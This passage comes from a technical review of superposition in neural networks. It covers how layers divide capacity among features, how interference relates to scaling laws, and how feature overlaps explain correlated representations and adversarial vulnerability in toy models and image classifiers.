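where σᵥ² is the variance of the values of active features. Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it. The same 1/d scaling appears in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* when superposition is strong.

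The factor σᵥ² appears because a single gain corrects only one feature value exactly. If every active feature has the same value, this leading term is zero. The simpler rule keeps the gain at 1, so it overestimates the loss for on/off features and probably underestimates how many the network should store.

Weight decay, as well as reconstruction loss, helps determine how many features a network stores. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* used it to move toy models between weak and strong superposition on the same kind of data. Neither calculation includes a weight-decay penalty.

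### Unequal importance and rare features

If features differ in importance and frequency, each can have its own threshold, and the condition for storing a new one becomes

I (1 − θ² − σ² − leakage/p) > (1/d) Σ Iⱼ (Q(tⱼ) + pⱼ)

On the left, I, p, θ and the leakage are those of the new feature. The sum on the right covers all the features already stored and measures how sensitive their readers are to extra noise, weighted by how much the readers' errors matter.

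The right side is the same for every candidate feature, so it acts as a threshold that rises as the layer stores more features. With 100,000 features of average importance 1 in the running example's layer, a new feature with the same frequency is worth storing if its importance is above 0.03. With a million features the minimum is 0.41, and at 1.7 million it reaches 1. Important features raise the threshold more than unimportant ones, because the sum weights each reader's error by its importance.

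The new feature's activation probability doesn't appear on the right side because it cancels, as in the two-feature example. Storing a feature that is ten times rarer reduces the error by a tenth as much, but it also disturbs the other readers a tenth as often. A network can therefore gain from storing features that hardly ever occur, such as facts about obscure people, as long as they matter when they do occur.

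The new feature's own leakage limits how rare it can be and still lower the loss. Its reader picks up noise from the other features on nearly every input, whether or not the new feature appears, so the leakage does not shrink as p does. If the new feature had to use the same threshold as the million existing ones, storing it would stop lowering the loss once it was rarer than about one input in 116,000. With a threshold tuned to its own frequency, the leakage falls quickly and the limit is around one in 200 million.

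The second figure is optimistic because it relies on the normal approximation more than five standard deviations from the mean. Inputs with unusually many active features, or a few very strong ones, would leak more than the approximation predicts. A network also has to learn a feature before it can store it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that rare features are learned slowly, so training may end well before the loss stops favouring storage.

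Trained toy models drop features that are too rare. Elhage and colleagues started with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon and varied the activation probability of one. As that feature became rarer, the other four moved towards it, leaving it less space. Below a certain probability, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature had no direction. The loss curves of the two arrangements cross at that point, as in the phase diagrams.

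We can roughly estimate how frequent a fifth feature must be by assuming zero biases and counting only inputs with one active on/off feature. Four features stored as two opposite pairs cause no interference error on these inputs. With five features stored as unit directions in a pentagon, each active feature causes an error of 0.31² in each of its two neighbours, or 0.19 in total. The four ordinary features, each active with probability p, therefore add 0.76p to the loss, whether or not the fifth ever occurs. Storing the fifth saves 0.81 times its own activation probability, so it lowers the loss only if the fifth is at least 94% as frequent as the others. The trained networks had negative biases and could stretch the pentagon. Both reduce the interference, so these networks could keep much rarer features.

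Guo and colleagues found the same preference in larger models. When activation probabilities followed a power law, with a few common features and many rare ones, networks narrower than the critical width mostly stored the common ones. The critical width was larger than for equally frequent features with the same average number active, because the rarest features were the last to be worth storing. The total loss was still lower, because the features the network dropped rarely appeared.

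## How width is shared among features of unequal importance and frequency

A network can give a feature a whole dimension or a fraction of one. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls this fraction the feature's capacity, and treats the layer's width as a fixed total to divide among the features.

### Feature capacity

The capacity of feature i is

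Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², summing over every j, including i

If all directions have length 1, a feature's capacity is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of its squared overlaps with the other features. A feature without a direction has capacity 0. Elhage and colleagues had introduced this quantity under the name "dimensionality". A feature perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. In an opposite pair, the overlap is −1, so each feature has capacity 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. In a triangle of directions 120° apart, each feature has two overlaps of −0.5 and a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3.

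| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own dimension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | 5/3 | 3/8 |
| Random directions, running example | 1,000,000 | 4,096 | about 244 | about 0.004 |

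In all but the last row, the capacities add up to exactly the number of dimensions. The random directions come to about 4,079 out of 4,096. The total can never exceed d, for any set of directions of any lengths:

1. Row i of WᵀW lists the inner products of feature i with every feature. Divide the row by its length to get a unit vector uᵢ with m entries. The capacity of feature i is the square of the i-th entry of uᵢ.
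2. Every row of WᵀW is a combination of the d rows of W, so all the vectors uᵢ lie in one subspace of at most d dimensions.
3. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and project it onto this subspace. The i-th entry of uᵢ is uᵢ · eᵢ, which cannot be larger than the length of the projection, because uᵢ has length 1 and lies in the subspace. So Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the projection.
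4. Choose perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The squared length of the projection of eᵢ is the sum of the squares of their i-th entries. Summed over all i, this gives the total squared length of the spanning vectors, which is at most d.

The squared length in step 3 is feature i's leverage, so a feature's capacity, which describes the tied reader, is at most its leverage, which describes the best linear reader. Scherlis and colleagues also show that if the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance, capacity is the squared correlation between a feature's value and its tied reading without a threshold. In the running example, such a reading would explain only about 0.4% of the feature's variance.

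Capacity ignores the sign of an overlap, so two features with identical directions have a capacity of 1/2 each, the same as two features with opposite directions. No readout can separate features with identical directions, so a network can use its whole capacity budget and still not work.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose more capacity for a feature never raises the loss. If a little extra capacity would lower the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving some from B to A lowers the total loss. At the lowest loss, no such move helps, so all features with a partial share must have the same marginal value, the reduction in loss per unit of extra capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above this common level when it has one, and it gets nothing if its marginal value is below the level even at zero capacity.

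The rule also requires that the network can divide the budget in any way. Scherlis and colleagues prove that for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to d, some set of directions has those capacities.

Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra amount is worth less than the one before. If returns increase, sharing is unstable. When two features are equally valuable, moving capacity from the first to the second makes further capacity worth more to the second and less to the first, so continuing to move it lowers the loss until the second has a whole dimension or the first has none.

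To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues use a model simple enough to solve exactly. The target is a single number, a weighted sum of squared feature values:

y = Σ gᵢ xᵢ²

The weight gᵢ plays the part of importance. The network has d neurons. Each takes an inner product with x and squares it, and the output is the sum of the squares plus a bias. The features are independent and have mean 0, variance 1 and the same average fourth power, F. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

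(F − 1) Σ (‖wᵢ‖² − gᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different features. The first sum penalises a wrong response to each xᵢ², a quantity whose variance is F − 1. The second penalises products such as x₁x₂, which overlapping directions add to the output although the target has none. For features standardised in this way, F is the kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variance comes from rare, large values. Rarer features have a higher kurtosis, which raises the cost of responding wrongly to a feature while the cost of interference stays the same.

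The interference on feature i depends only on its own squared length nᵢ and its own capacity, because the definition of capacity makes the sum of its squared inner products with the others nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). The marginal value of capacity is then 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)². For a given capacity, the best squared length satisfies

nᵢ/Cᵢ = (F − 1) gᵢ / ((F − 3) Cᵢ + 2)

The right side falls as Cᵢ grows only if the kurtosis F is greater than 3, so returns diminish and features share dimensions only above that value. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. At or below 3, the d features with the largest weights each get a dimension and the others get none.

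When F is above 3, let ρ be the value of nᵢ/Cᵢ common to all the sharing features. Setting Cᵢ to 1 in the formula shows that a feature gets a whole dimension if gᵢ is above ρ, and setting Cᵢ to 0 shows that it gets nothing if gᵢ is below 2ρ/(F − 1).

The range between the limits widens quickly as features become rarer. If an active feature takes values spread evenly around zero, F is 1.8/p, so sharing begins when p falls below 0.6. At p = 0.01, features share dimensions if their weights are between ρ/90 and ρ. With six features, three neurons, p = 0.1 and five weights equal to 1, the sixth feature gets no dimension if its weight is below 0.18 and a whole one if its weight is above about 2.1. At p = 0.01, the limits are 0.02 and about 2.5. Rarity mostly helps the unimportant features, which now get a small share.

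The kurtosis threshold is specific to this model, which squares its inputs and computes one number rather than reproducing every feature. Scherlis and colleagues compared the model with the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using squared, ReLU and GELU activations in both. In every version, when features were common, a feature's capacity switched abruptly between zero and a whole dimension, and when features were rare, there was a region where they shared dimensions. But in the toy model, capacity stayed at 1/2 over a large part of the diagram instead of changing smoothly. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in the toy model could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the rest, which never happened in the quadratic model.

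### Plateaus and geometric arrangements

The value 1/2 also stood out when Elhage and colleagues trained their toy model with a width of 30 and 400 equally important, equally rare features, and varied how rare the features were. The sum of the features' squared lengths roughly counts the stored features, so 30 divided by that sum is roughly the number of dimensions per stored feature.

This ratio fell unevenly as the features became rarer, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. The plateau at 1/2, where the network stored about 60 features as 30 mutually perpendicular opposite pairs, covered a wide range of sparsity. The ratio hardly depended on the number of available features, as long as there were many more features than dimensions, and doubling the width doubled the number stored.

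The capacities of individual features clustered at more values: 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 0. The features had formed small groups in perpendicular subspaces, with the shapes in the table above. These shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere. For five electrons, the solution is a triangle with one point above it and one below. The average capacity in this shape is 3/5, but the three features in the triangle each have 2/3 and the two in the opposite pair each have 1/2, because the triangle and the pair lie in perpendicular subspaces and only features in the same subspace interfere.

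Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to d exactly when the features split into perpendicular groups like these and each group covers its own subspace evenly. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) analyse the same structure using the eigenvalues of WWᵀ and classify the triangles, polygons and antiprisms of the earlier work in one scheme.

The theorem allows one large group or many small ones, and the quadratic model always forms a large one. Scherlis and colleagues suggest why the storage model instead forms small ones. Within a group, a feature's squared length is proportional to its capacity. One large group can divide its capacity freely, but the capacities then determine the features' relative lengths. Small groups must each have a whole number of dimensions, but the network can scale each group's lengths separately. The quadratic model loses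 nothing with one large group, because its best lengths follow the proportionality rule anyway. The storage model seems to benefit from scaling groups separately.

Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might be "too elegant to be true" and at least partly a quirk of the toy model. The shapes probably matter less in wide layers with many active features. The calculation by Guo and colleagues assumes no such shapes, and it predicted the loss of their large networks well.

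Frequency affects a feature's share of the width too. In the pentagon experiment, making one feature more common pushed the other four away from it, which gave it more room. Guo and colleagues found the same tendency in networks with power-law frequencies. They used leverage to measure how many dimensions each feature occupies, and calculated how the best arrangement changes when frequencies become slightly unequal. More frequent features get more leverage and receive less noise, so they need less filtering. Their directions are therefore shorter and their biases less negative.

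The main calculation treats every stored feature alike, so its predicted loss at large widths depends only on the average activation probability. Trained networks had a lower loss when the probabilities were unequal, because they gave more room to the features that appeared most often. A correction for this reallocation is accurate only when the inequality is mild.

### How loss falls as width grows

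The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size, which is called a neural scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* proposes that interference explains part of it. The researchers trained the toy model with 10,240 features, one active on average, at widths d from 8 to 1,024, and fitted the loss to 1/dᵃ. An exponent a of 1 means that doubling the width halves the loss.

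They controlled superposition through weight decay. With enough decay, only the most frequent features kept directions of appreciable length, which they call weak superposition. To produce strong superposition, in which every feature has a direction, they reversed the decay so that it pushed each direction towards length 1.

In weak superposition, most of the loss comes from the features the network drops. Suppose the i-th most frequent feature has an activation probability proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network stores the first d features perfectly. The remaining loss is proportional to the total probability of the later features, which falls as 1/d^(α−1). At α = 1.2 the exponent is 0.2, so doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%. With other frequency distributions, the loss does not follow a power law.

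In strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps, whose mean square cannot fall below about 1/d. In the threshold formulas for on/off features, the best threshold, measured in standard deviations of the noise, depends on the activation probability and not on the width. A fixed fraction of the noise therefore gets through. Both the leakage and the error from shrinking active features are then proportional to σ², or k/d, so the loss also scales as 1/d. In the running example, doubling the width to 8,192 would halve the total error from about 29 to about 15.

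The trained networks matched this closely. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. At the same width, strong superposition gave a lower loss than weak superposition.

Steeper frequency laws changed the exponent. The researchers explain this by dividing the features into two groups. A set of directions whose overlaps all have the same size can contain at most d(d+1)/2 members, and in the trained networks about d²/2 of the most frequent features had small overlaps of around 1/√d. The rest were crowded together, with large overlaps that shrank little as the width grew. Their contribution to the loss is proportional to the total probability of all features beyond number d²/2, which falls as 1/d^(2(α−1)). The measured exponents followed a simple rule:

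exponent ≈ the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1)

The change comes at α = 1.5, and at α = 2 the exponent is about 2.

This rule is an observation, as the researchers acknowledge, and the two-group picture does not fully explain it. If the two contributions added up, the one that falls more slowly would dominate at large widths, and the exponent would be the smaller of the two numbers. The researchers suggest that training shifts the arrangement towards whichever gives the faster decline. They also trained networks wide enough for every feature to join the first group. On their account, the exponent should then always be 1. It still rose above 1 for steep frequency laws, but stayed below 2(α − 1). They conclude that the picture is too simple, and that the room a feature gets probably shrinks gradually as its frequency falls.

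The 1/d decline also holds only above the critical width that Guo and colleagues found. Reversed weight decay hides this condition because it forces the network to store every feature.

### The comparison with language models

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* then compares the toy model with four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. It treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature whose direction is the token's row in the output head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token. These models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions.

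The researchers found that no token's row had a length near zero, so every token had a direction, as in strong superposition. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/d, although the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model's rule predicts a loss exponent of 1.

They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

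loss = C/dᵃ + constant

The constant represents the part of the loss that would remain at any width, such as the unpredictability of language. Each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection had its own constant, but all shared the same C and exponent, for 18 fitted parameters in total. The exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. A separate estimate from published results on the Chinchilla models, a family trained by DeepMind, gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

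Both values are close to 1, but many different mechanisms could produce them. Wider models in these families are also deeper. The number of parameters grows roughly as depth times the square of width, and the researchers found that it rose as about the 2.5th power of width, and closer to the cube in large models. The fit therefore measures the combined effect of greater width and depth.

Depth alone could produce a similar exponent. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the loss of language models falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. It attributes this to most layers making similar small corrections whose errors average out, an explanation that does not involve overlapping features. If depth grew in proportion to width, a loss that depended only on depth would also fall as 1/d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* accepts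 that the fitted term probably contains a depth component, and argues that the two components should be of similar size in models with a well-chosen shape. The depth paper also cannot rule out other causes of its exponent.

The overlaps in the output head don't settle the question either, because random directions would show the same 1/d decline. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the head but do not identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) raises the related objection that inner products between feature directions describe a single bottleneck, not the whole computation of a deep model.

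Relating the overlaps to a language model's loss also relies on a simplified case. The researchers assume that the final vector points exactly along the correct token's row, and expand the loss for small overlaps. The squared overlaps then contribute a term that falls as 1/d. In this case, however, longer rows would reduce the loss without limit. The researchers argue that real text prevents this because several different words can often come next. They also found that typical row lengths changed little with model size.

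Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. Training models of different widths but equal depth would remove one of the confounding factors. Guo and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind from Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained small networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width that scaled as k log(m/k), the networks' loss stopped improving, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features.

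### Training time under a bottleneck

Loss also falls as a power of training time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, studied how a bottleneck changes the exponent. Their networks learned to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed number, which was 1/i^β for feature i. The activation probability of feature i was proportional to 1/i^α, so later features were both rarer and less important.

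With as many dimensions as features, the network learns each multiplier separately, at a speed proportional to how often the feature appears. By time t it has learned roughly the first t^(1/α) features. The loss from the remaining ones is proportional to the sum of 1/i^(α+2β) over all later features, so it falls with time as a power law with exponent

(α + 2β − 1)/α

For α = 1.1 and β = 0, the exponent is only about 0.09. The trained networks matched the formula.

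The researchers then compressed the features through a fixed random matrix into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. The network learned a square matrix in the smaller space, read the features back with the same random directions, and applied a bias and a ReLU. With compression, the exponent was about 1 in the middle of training, regardless of α and β. In the example above, that is more than ten times the exponent without compression. The researchers attribute the change to mixing: an update driven by a common feature also changes weights that rare features use, so the network learns all the features in parallel.

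The researchers did not derive the exponent of 1. Their analysis of the model without a ReLU explains why mixing speeds up the learning of rare features, but they found the exponent of 1 only in networks with a ReLU and a bias. The uncompressed networks had neither, so the two kinds of network differed in more than width. The random directions stayed fixed throughout training, so unlike the toy models, the network could not give more capacity to frequent features. The faster learning does not last, because the width limits how low the loss can go. When the researchers compared networks using the same amount of computation, the best width roughly doubled for every tenfold increase in computation.

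*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), by Liu and Gore, extends these results into the hypothesis that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current scaling laws, while changes in architecture or data alter only the coefficients, such as C in the fit above. The paper proposes this before full verification. Liu and Gore also co-wrote the papers on width, depth, training time and the critical width, so the agreement between those papers is not independent confirmation. The toy model already limits the hypothesis, because its exponent depends on the data once α exceeds 1.5. Language avoids this dependence only if the frequencies of its underlying features fall about as slowly as those of its tokens, and the researchers measured only the tokens.

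## When overlaps are not random: correlated features and adversarial inputs

The square-root law assumes that the active features' overlaps with a reader have independent signs. If every overlap were +1/√d, the error in the running example would be about 1.5 instead of 0.16, and it would grow in proportion to k instead of √k.

Overlaps can shift the reading substantially even when only some of them agree in sign. If k overlaps each have size 1/√d and a share q of them is positive, the reading shifts by (2q − 1)k/√d. At d = 4,096, 55 positive and 45 negative overlaps shift it by 10/64, or 0.16, which is as large as the typical random error. With 75 positive and 25 negative, the shift is 0.78, enough to push an absent feature over a threshold of 0.5.

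Random directions produce such imbalances only by chance, on a few inputs. The imbalances become systematic if training aligns the directions of features that often appear together, or if an adversary chooses the input.

### Features that occur together

An aligned error is harmless, or even useful, if the feature being read is usually present when the others are. For example, if four words always appear together, a network can store all four along the same direction, each with squared length 1/4, so every inner product between them is also 1/4. When the words are present, each reading is 4 × 1/4 = 1, which is correct, even though three quarters of it is interference from the other words. The four words take up one dimension instead of four, and the squared lengths of their directions add up to 1 instead of 4.

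The arrangement fails when only some of the words appear. If one appears alone, all four readers output 1/4. The total squared error is (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)², or 0.75, hardly better than the error of 1 from storing nothing. If three appear without the fourth, all four readers output 3/4 and the error is again 0.75.

Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and studied it with word statistics from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words. Each of the roughly 1.6 million training examples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of these words that appears in them and a 0 for each that doesn't. They trained the toy model with tied directions, a bias and a ReLU, and also trained a version without the ReLU for comparison.

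The version without a ReLU is easy to analyse. The best it can do is to project the data onto its first d principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. In the four-word example, the single direction is the first principal component. If the data vary only within those d directions, the reconstruction is exact, and the interference on feature i is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ

The interference is then proportional to the feature's own value and supplies exactly the part of the reading that the short direction leaves out. Real text varies somewhat in every direction, which leaves some error. A ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of this error, so the two mechanisms can work together in one network.

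Weight decay favours constructive interference because it penalises the total squared length of the directions. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so the total is roughly the number of stored features. A projection onto d principal components, which uses constructive interference, has a total of d. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 with filtering and 1,000 with the projection. Narrow layers also favour constructive interference because they have too few dimensions to separate the words.

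In trained networks with a width of 200, the directions for related words, such as sports terms or personal names, formed clusters. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 and came back when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months appear together more often than distant ones. A linear decoder recovered the month words with an R² of 0.98 even though no month's direction was perpendicular to all the others.

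The network relied on context to reconstruct many rarer words. Its R² for "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members was above 0.5 in ordinary text but near zero when the input contained only that one word. In 81% of the validation examples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved its reconstruction. The network's output for "Christmas" was only about 0.2 when the word appeared alone, and words such as "December" raised it towards 1. When all twelve month words appeared, their overlaps with "Christmas" nearly cancelled, so they did not cause a false reading of it.

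This makes readings less accurate when features appear in unusual combinations. The negative bias that stops "December" from triggering "Christmas" also lowers the reading of "Christmas" in a text about something else. Nearby weather terms improved the reading of "mbar", a unit of air pressure, in every validation example, but the network could not reconstruct "mbar" in an unusual context. Even words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, formed meaningful clusters, so a cluster of related directions is weak evidence that a network can distinguish the features in it.

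Correlation also changes the benefit of storing one more feature. If the stored features already predict a share r of the new feature's variance, leaving it out adds an error of p(1 − p)(1 − r) instead of p(1 − p). For "Beatles", r is at least about a half, so giving it its own direction would reduce the error by at most about half as much as the calculation for independent features suggests. More active features need not mean more noise. When Prieto and colleagues put more text into each example, more words were active on average, but fewer principal components were needed to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output.

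These results seem to contradict the 2022 toy models, in which correlated features tended to be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that were always present or absent together, though their values varied independently. With enough room, the networks gave these features perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed the directions side by side, and with even less, they used a single direction to represent the sum of the two features. In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

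Width accounts for most of the difference. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks on twelve synthetic features correlated in a circle like the months. Below a width of 6, the ReLU network reproduced the circle. From 6 to 10 it stored the features as opposite pairs, and at 12 it gave each one its own dimension. In the text data, the months became perpendicular at a smaller width than the Roman numerals, probably because month names are more common. A single layer can contain some features that help one another and others that it keeps separate. The researchers do not yet have a full theory of which mechanism dominates, and their autoencoders all used tied directions.

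Circles and clusters can also arise without correlation in the data. In one of their experiments, a network learned to predict whether one US city lies north, south, east or west of another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, but the learned embeddings contained a map of the cities because the task required their coordinates. Keeping only the two coordinate directions reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those two reduced it to 22%.

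### Features that exclude each other

Features that rarely appear together can share a dimension at almost no cost. The earlier rule for two on/off features in one dimension extends to features that are not independent. Storing them in opposite directions now costs I₁ + I₂ times the probability that both are active, so it gives a lower loss than dropping feature 2 when

P(feature 1 is active, given that feature 2 is active) < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

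For independent features, the left side is p₁, as before. For features that never occur together, such as "this sentence is in French" and "this sentence is in German", it is 0, so sharing causes no interference, however common the features are. For features that always occur together, it is 1, and opposite directions are the worst choice because the values cancel whenever the features are active.

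Elhage and colleagues tested this with sets of features in which only one could be active at a time. In the trained networks, these features overlapped, mostly with negative inner products.

### An attacker who chooses the input

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker can make all the overlaps between features add up at once, whereas correlations in ordinary data do this for only some of them.

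In the toy model, changing the input features by a small vector δ changes the reading of feature i by the inner product of δ with row i of WᵀW. If the feature directions have length 1, that row contains a 1 for feature i and the overlaps between feature i and every other feature.

1. For a given length λ of δ, the inner product is largest when δ points along the row. The reading then changes by λ times the row's length.
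2. The squared length of the row is 1 plus the sum of the squared overlaps, which is 1 divided by the feature's capacity Cᵢ.
3. The largest possible change in the reading is therefore λ/√Cᵢ.

If the features are perpendicular, an input change δ of length λ can change a feature's reading by at most λ. In the running example the capacity is about 1/245, so the limit is about 15.6λ. An attacker can therefore raise an absent feature's reading from 0 to 1 with a δ of length 0.064, or 0.6% of the length of a typical input (10). This δ changes each of the million features by about 0.00006, and each change adds about a millionth to the reading. A random change of the same total length would shift the reading by about 0.001.

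The worst-case theorem on width, which requires close to k² dimensions, applies to at most k active features, so it does not cover this attack, which changes every feature a little. The attack assumes that the attacker can set each feature separately and give it small negative values. Someone who can only alter pixels or words has less freedom, because the earlier layers limit which combinations of features can arise. The amplification comes entirely from compressing the features. Adding a vector of length 1 directly to h would change any one reading by at most 1, with or without superposition.

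Elhage and colleagues measured adversarial vulnerability in trained toy models, allowing changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. They calculated the best attack on each feature because attacks found by gradient descent failed when most ReLUs were at zero. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This matches the formula for the squared error from an attack, λ²/Cᵢ, because 1/Cᵢ is the number of features per dimension when all features have equal capacity and fill the available width.

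*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* repeated the test with 100 features in 20 dimensions, training 30 models whose features ranged from always active to active on 10% of inputs. With the calculated attacks, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. With attacks found from the gradient, vulnerability also rose but dropped sharply where the network stored features as opposite pairs. The researchers don't explain the drop, but it shows that vulnerability depends on how features are arranged as well as on how many there are per dimension.

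Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether overlaps also predict the form of an attack. Their synthetic task provides several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence in total. The network squeezes the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. For a linear network, the best attack from class s to class t changes the evidence for every class c in proportion to

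w_c · (w_t − w_s)

The attack therefore alters evidence for classes unrelated to s or t. The researchers compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the loss. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each tested strength produced no successful attack. An attack counted only if the correct answer stayed the same, and with perpendicular directions the network's answer could change only if the correct answer changed too.

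Attacks transferred more often between networks trained on correlated data. An attack transfers if the two networks arrange their features in the same way, up to a rotation. With independent inputs, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When classes appeared in pairs, 33% worked. When all the classes followed one circular pattern of correlation, every network learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% worked. So the correlations that help a network save width also let someone who has trained a similar network predict its weak points.

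The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final classification and tested whether overlaps between classes in that layer predicted how attacks affected classes other than the source and the target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. Attacks still succeeded at 10 dimensions, so superposition in this layer can't be their only cause. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. When they removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay instead, the number of dimensions the representation effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

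### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data so that the network learns to resist them. If overlaps cause vulnerability, this should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that it reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks with a norm 80% as large as the input's.

Very rare features can be worth storing on ordinary inputs because they seldom disturb the other readers, but an attacker can use their overlaps on every input. A new feature in a random direction adds 1/d on average to the sum of squared overlaps at each reader, which adds λ²/d to the squared error that an attack of length λ causes there. In the running example, an attack of 10% of the input's length has λ = 1, so the extra error is 0.00024. Leaving the feature out adds at most 0.0001. Storing feature number 1,000,001 lowers the loss on ordinary inputs but raises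 it under attack, and a rarer or weaker feature offsets even less of the extra error. This estimate ignores the damage to readers other than the target, which would make storing the feature look worse.

Toy experiments agree with the prediction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained ones at the same sparsity. In a detailed comparison of two networks, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinarily trained one as in the robust one. Robust networks were also less vulnerable to attack than expected from their number of features per dimension.

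*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) examines which features adversarial training removes. It uses the same toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but multiplies the values of 30 "robust" features by 6 and those of 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. At each of four sparsity levels from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinarily trained network dropped none at the two highest levels.

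The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. Attacks could be up to 10% of the average input's length, and the large features make up almost all of that length. At a sparsity of 0.90, the permitted change is about 0.9, while an active small feature has a value of about 0.2. An attack can therefore erase a small feature, so no network could read it reliably. The experiment supports the idea that robust training drops features that provide little benefit, but it doesn't show that a network would drop moderately weak features, or that the features of real networks divide so clearly into large and small.

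Elimadi also reports that the overlaps of each kept feature add up to nearly −1 and takes this as a sign of opposite pairs, but a triangle (two overlaps of −1/2) or a tetrahedron (three of −1/3) gives the same total. The printed formula also multiplies the weight matrix in the order that compares the 20 dimensions, not the 100 features, so it is unclear exactly what the totals measure.

Results from image networks conflict. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* used existing versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained against attacks of different strengths on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately with the same number of active features, which the researchers interpret as a sign of less superposition. Attacked images also activated more autoencoder features than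 clean ones. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number from 126 to 351. Both results are indirect evidence, because autoencoder error can depend on other properties of the activations, and the changes made to attacked images may themselves activate more features.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They measured the number of "effective features" in a layer by training a sparse autoencoder and calculating each learned feature's share of the total activation. The count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, so four features with equal shares count as 4, and four with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. On 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, this measure correlated at 0.94 with one calculated directly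 from the models' weights.

They then trained networks of several sizes and designs against attacks on three image datasets:

| Condition | Change in effective features under adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| Smallest single-layer networks (8 units or filters) | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
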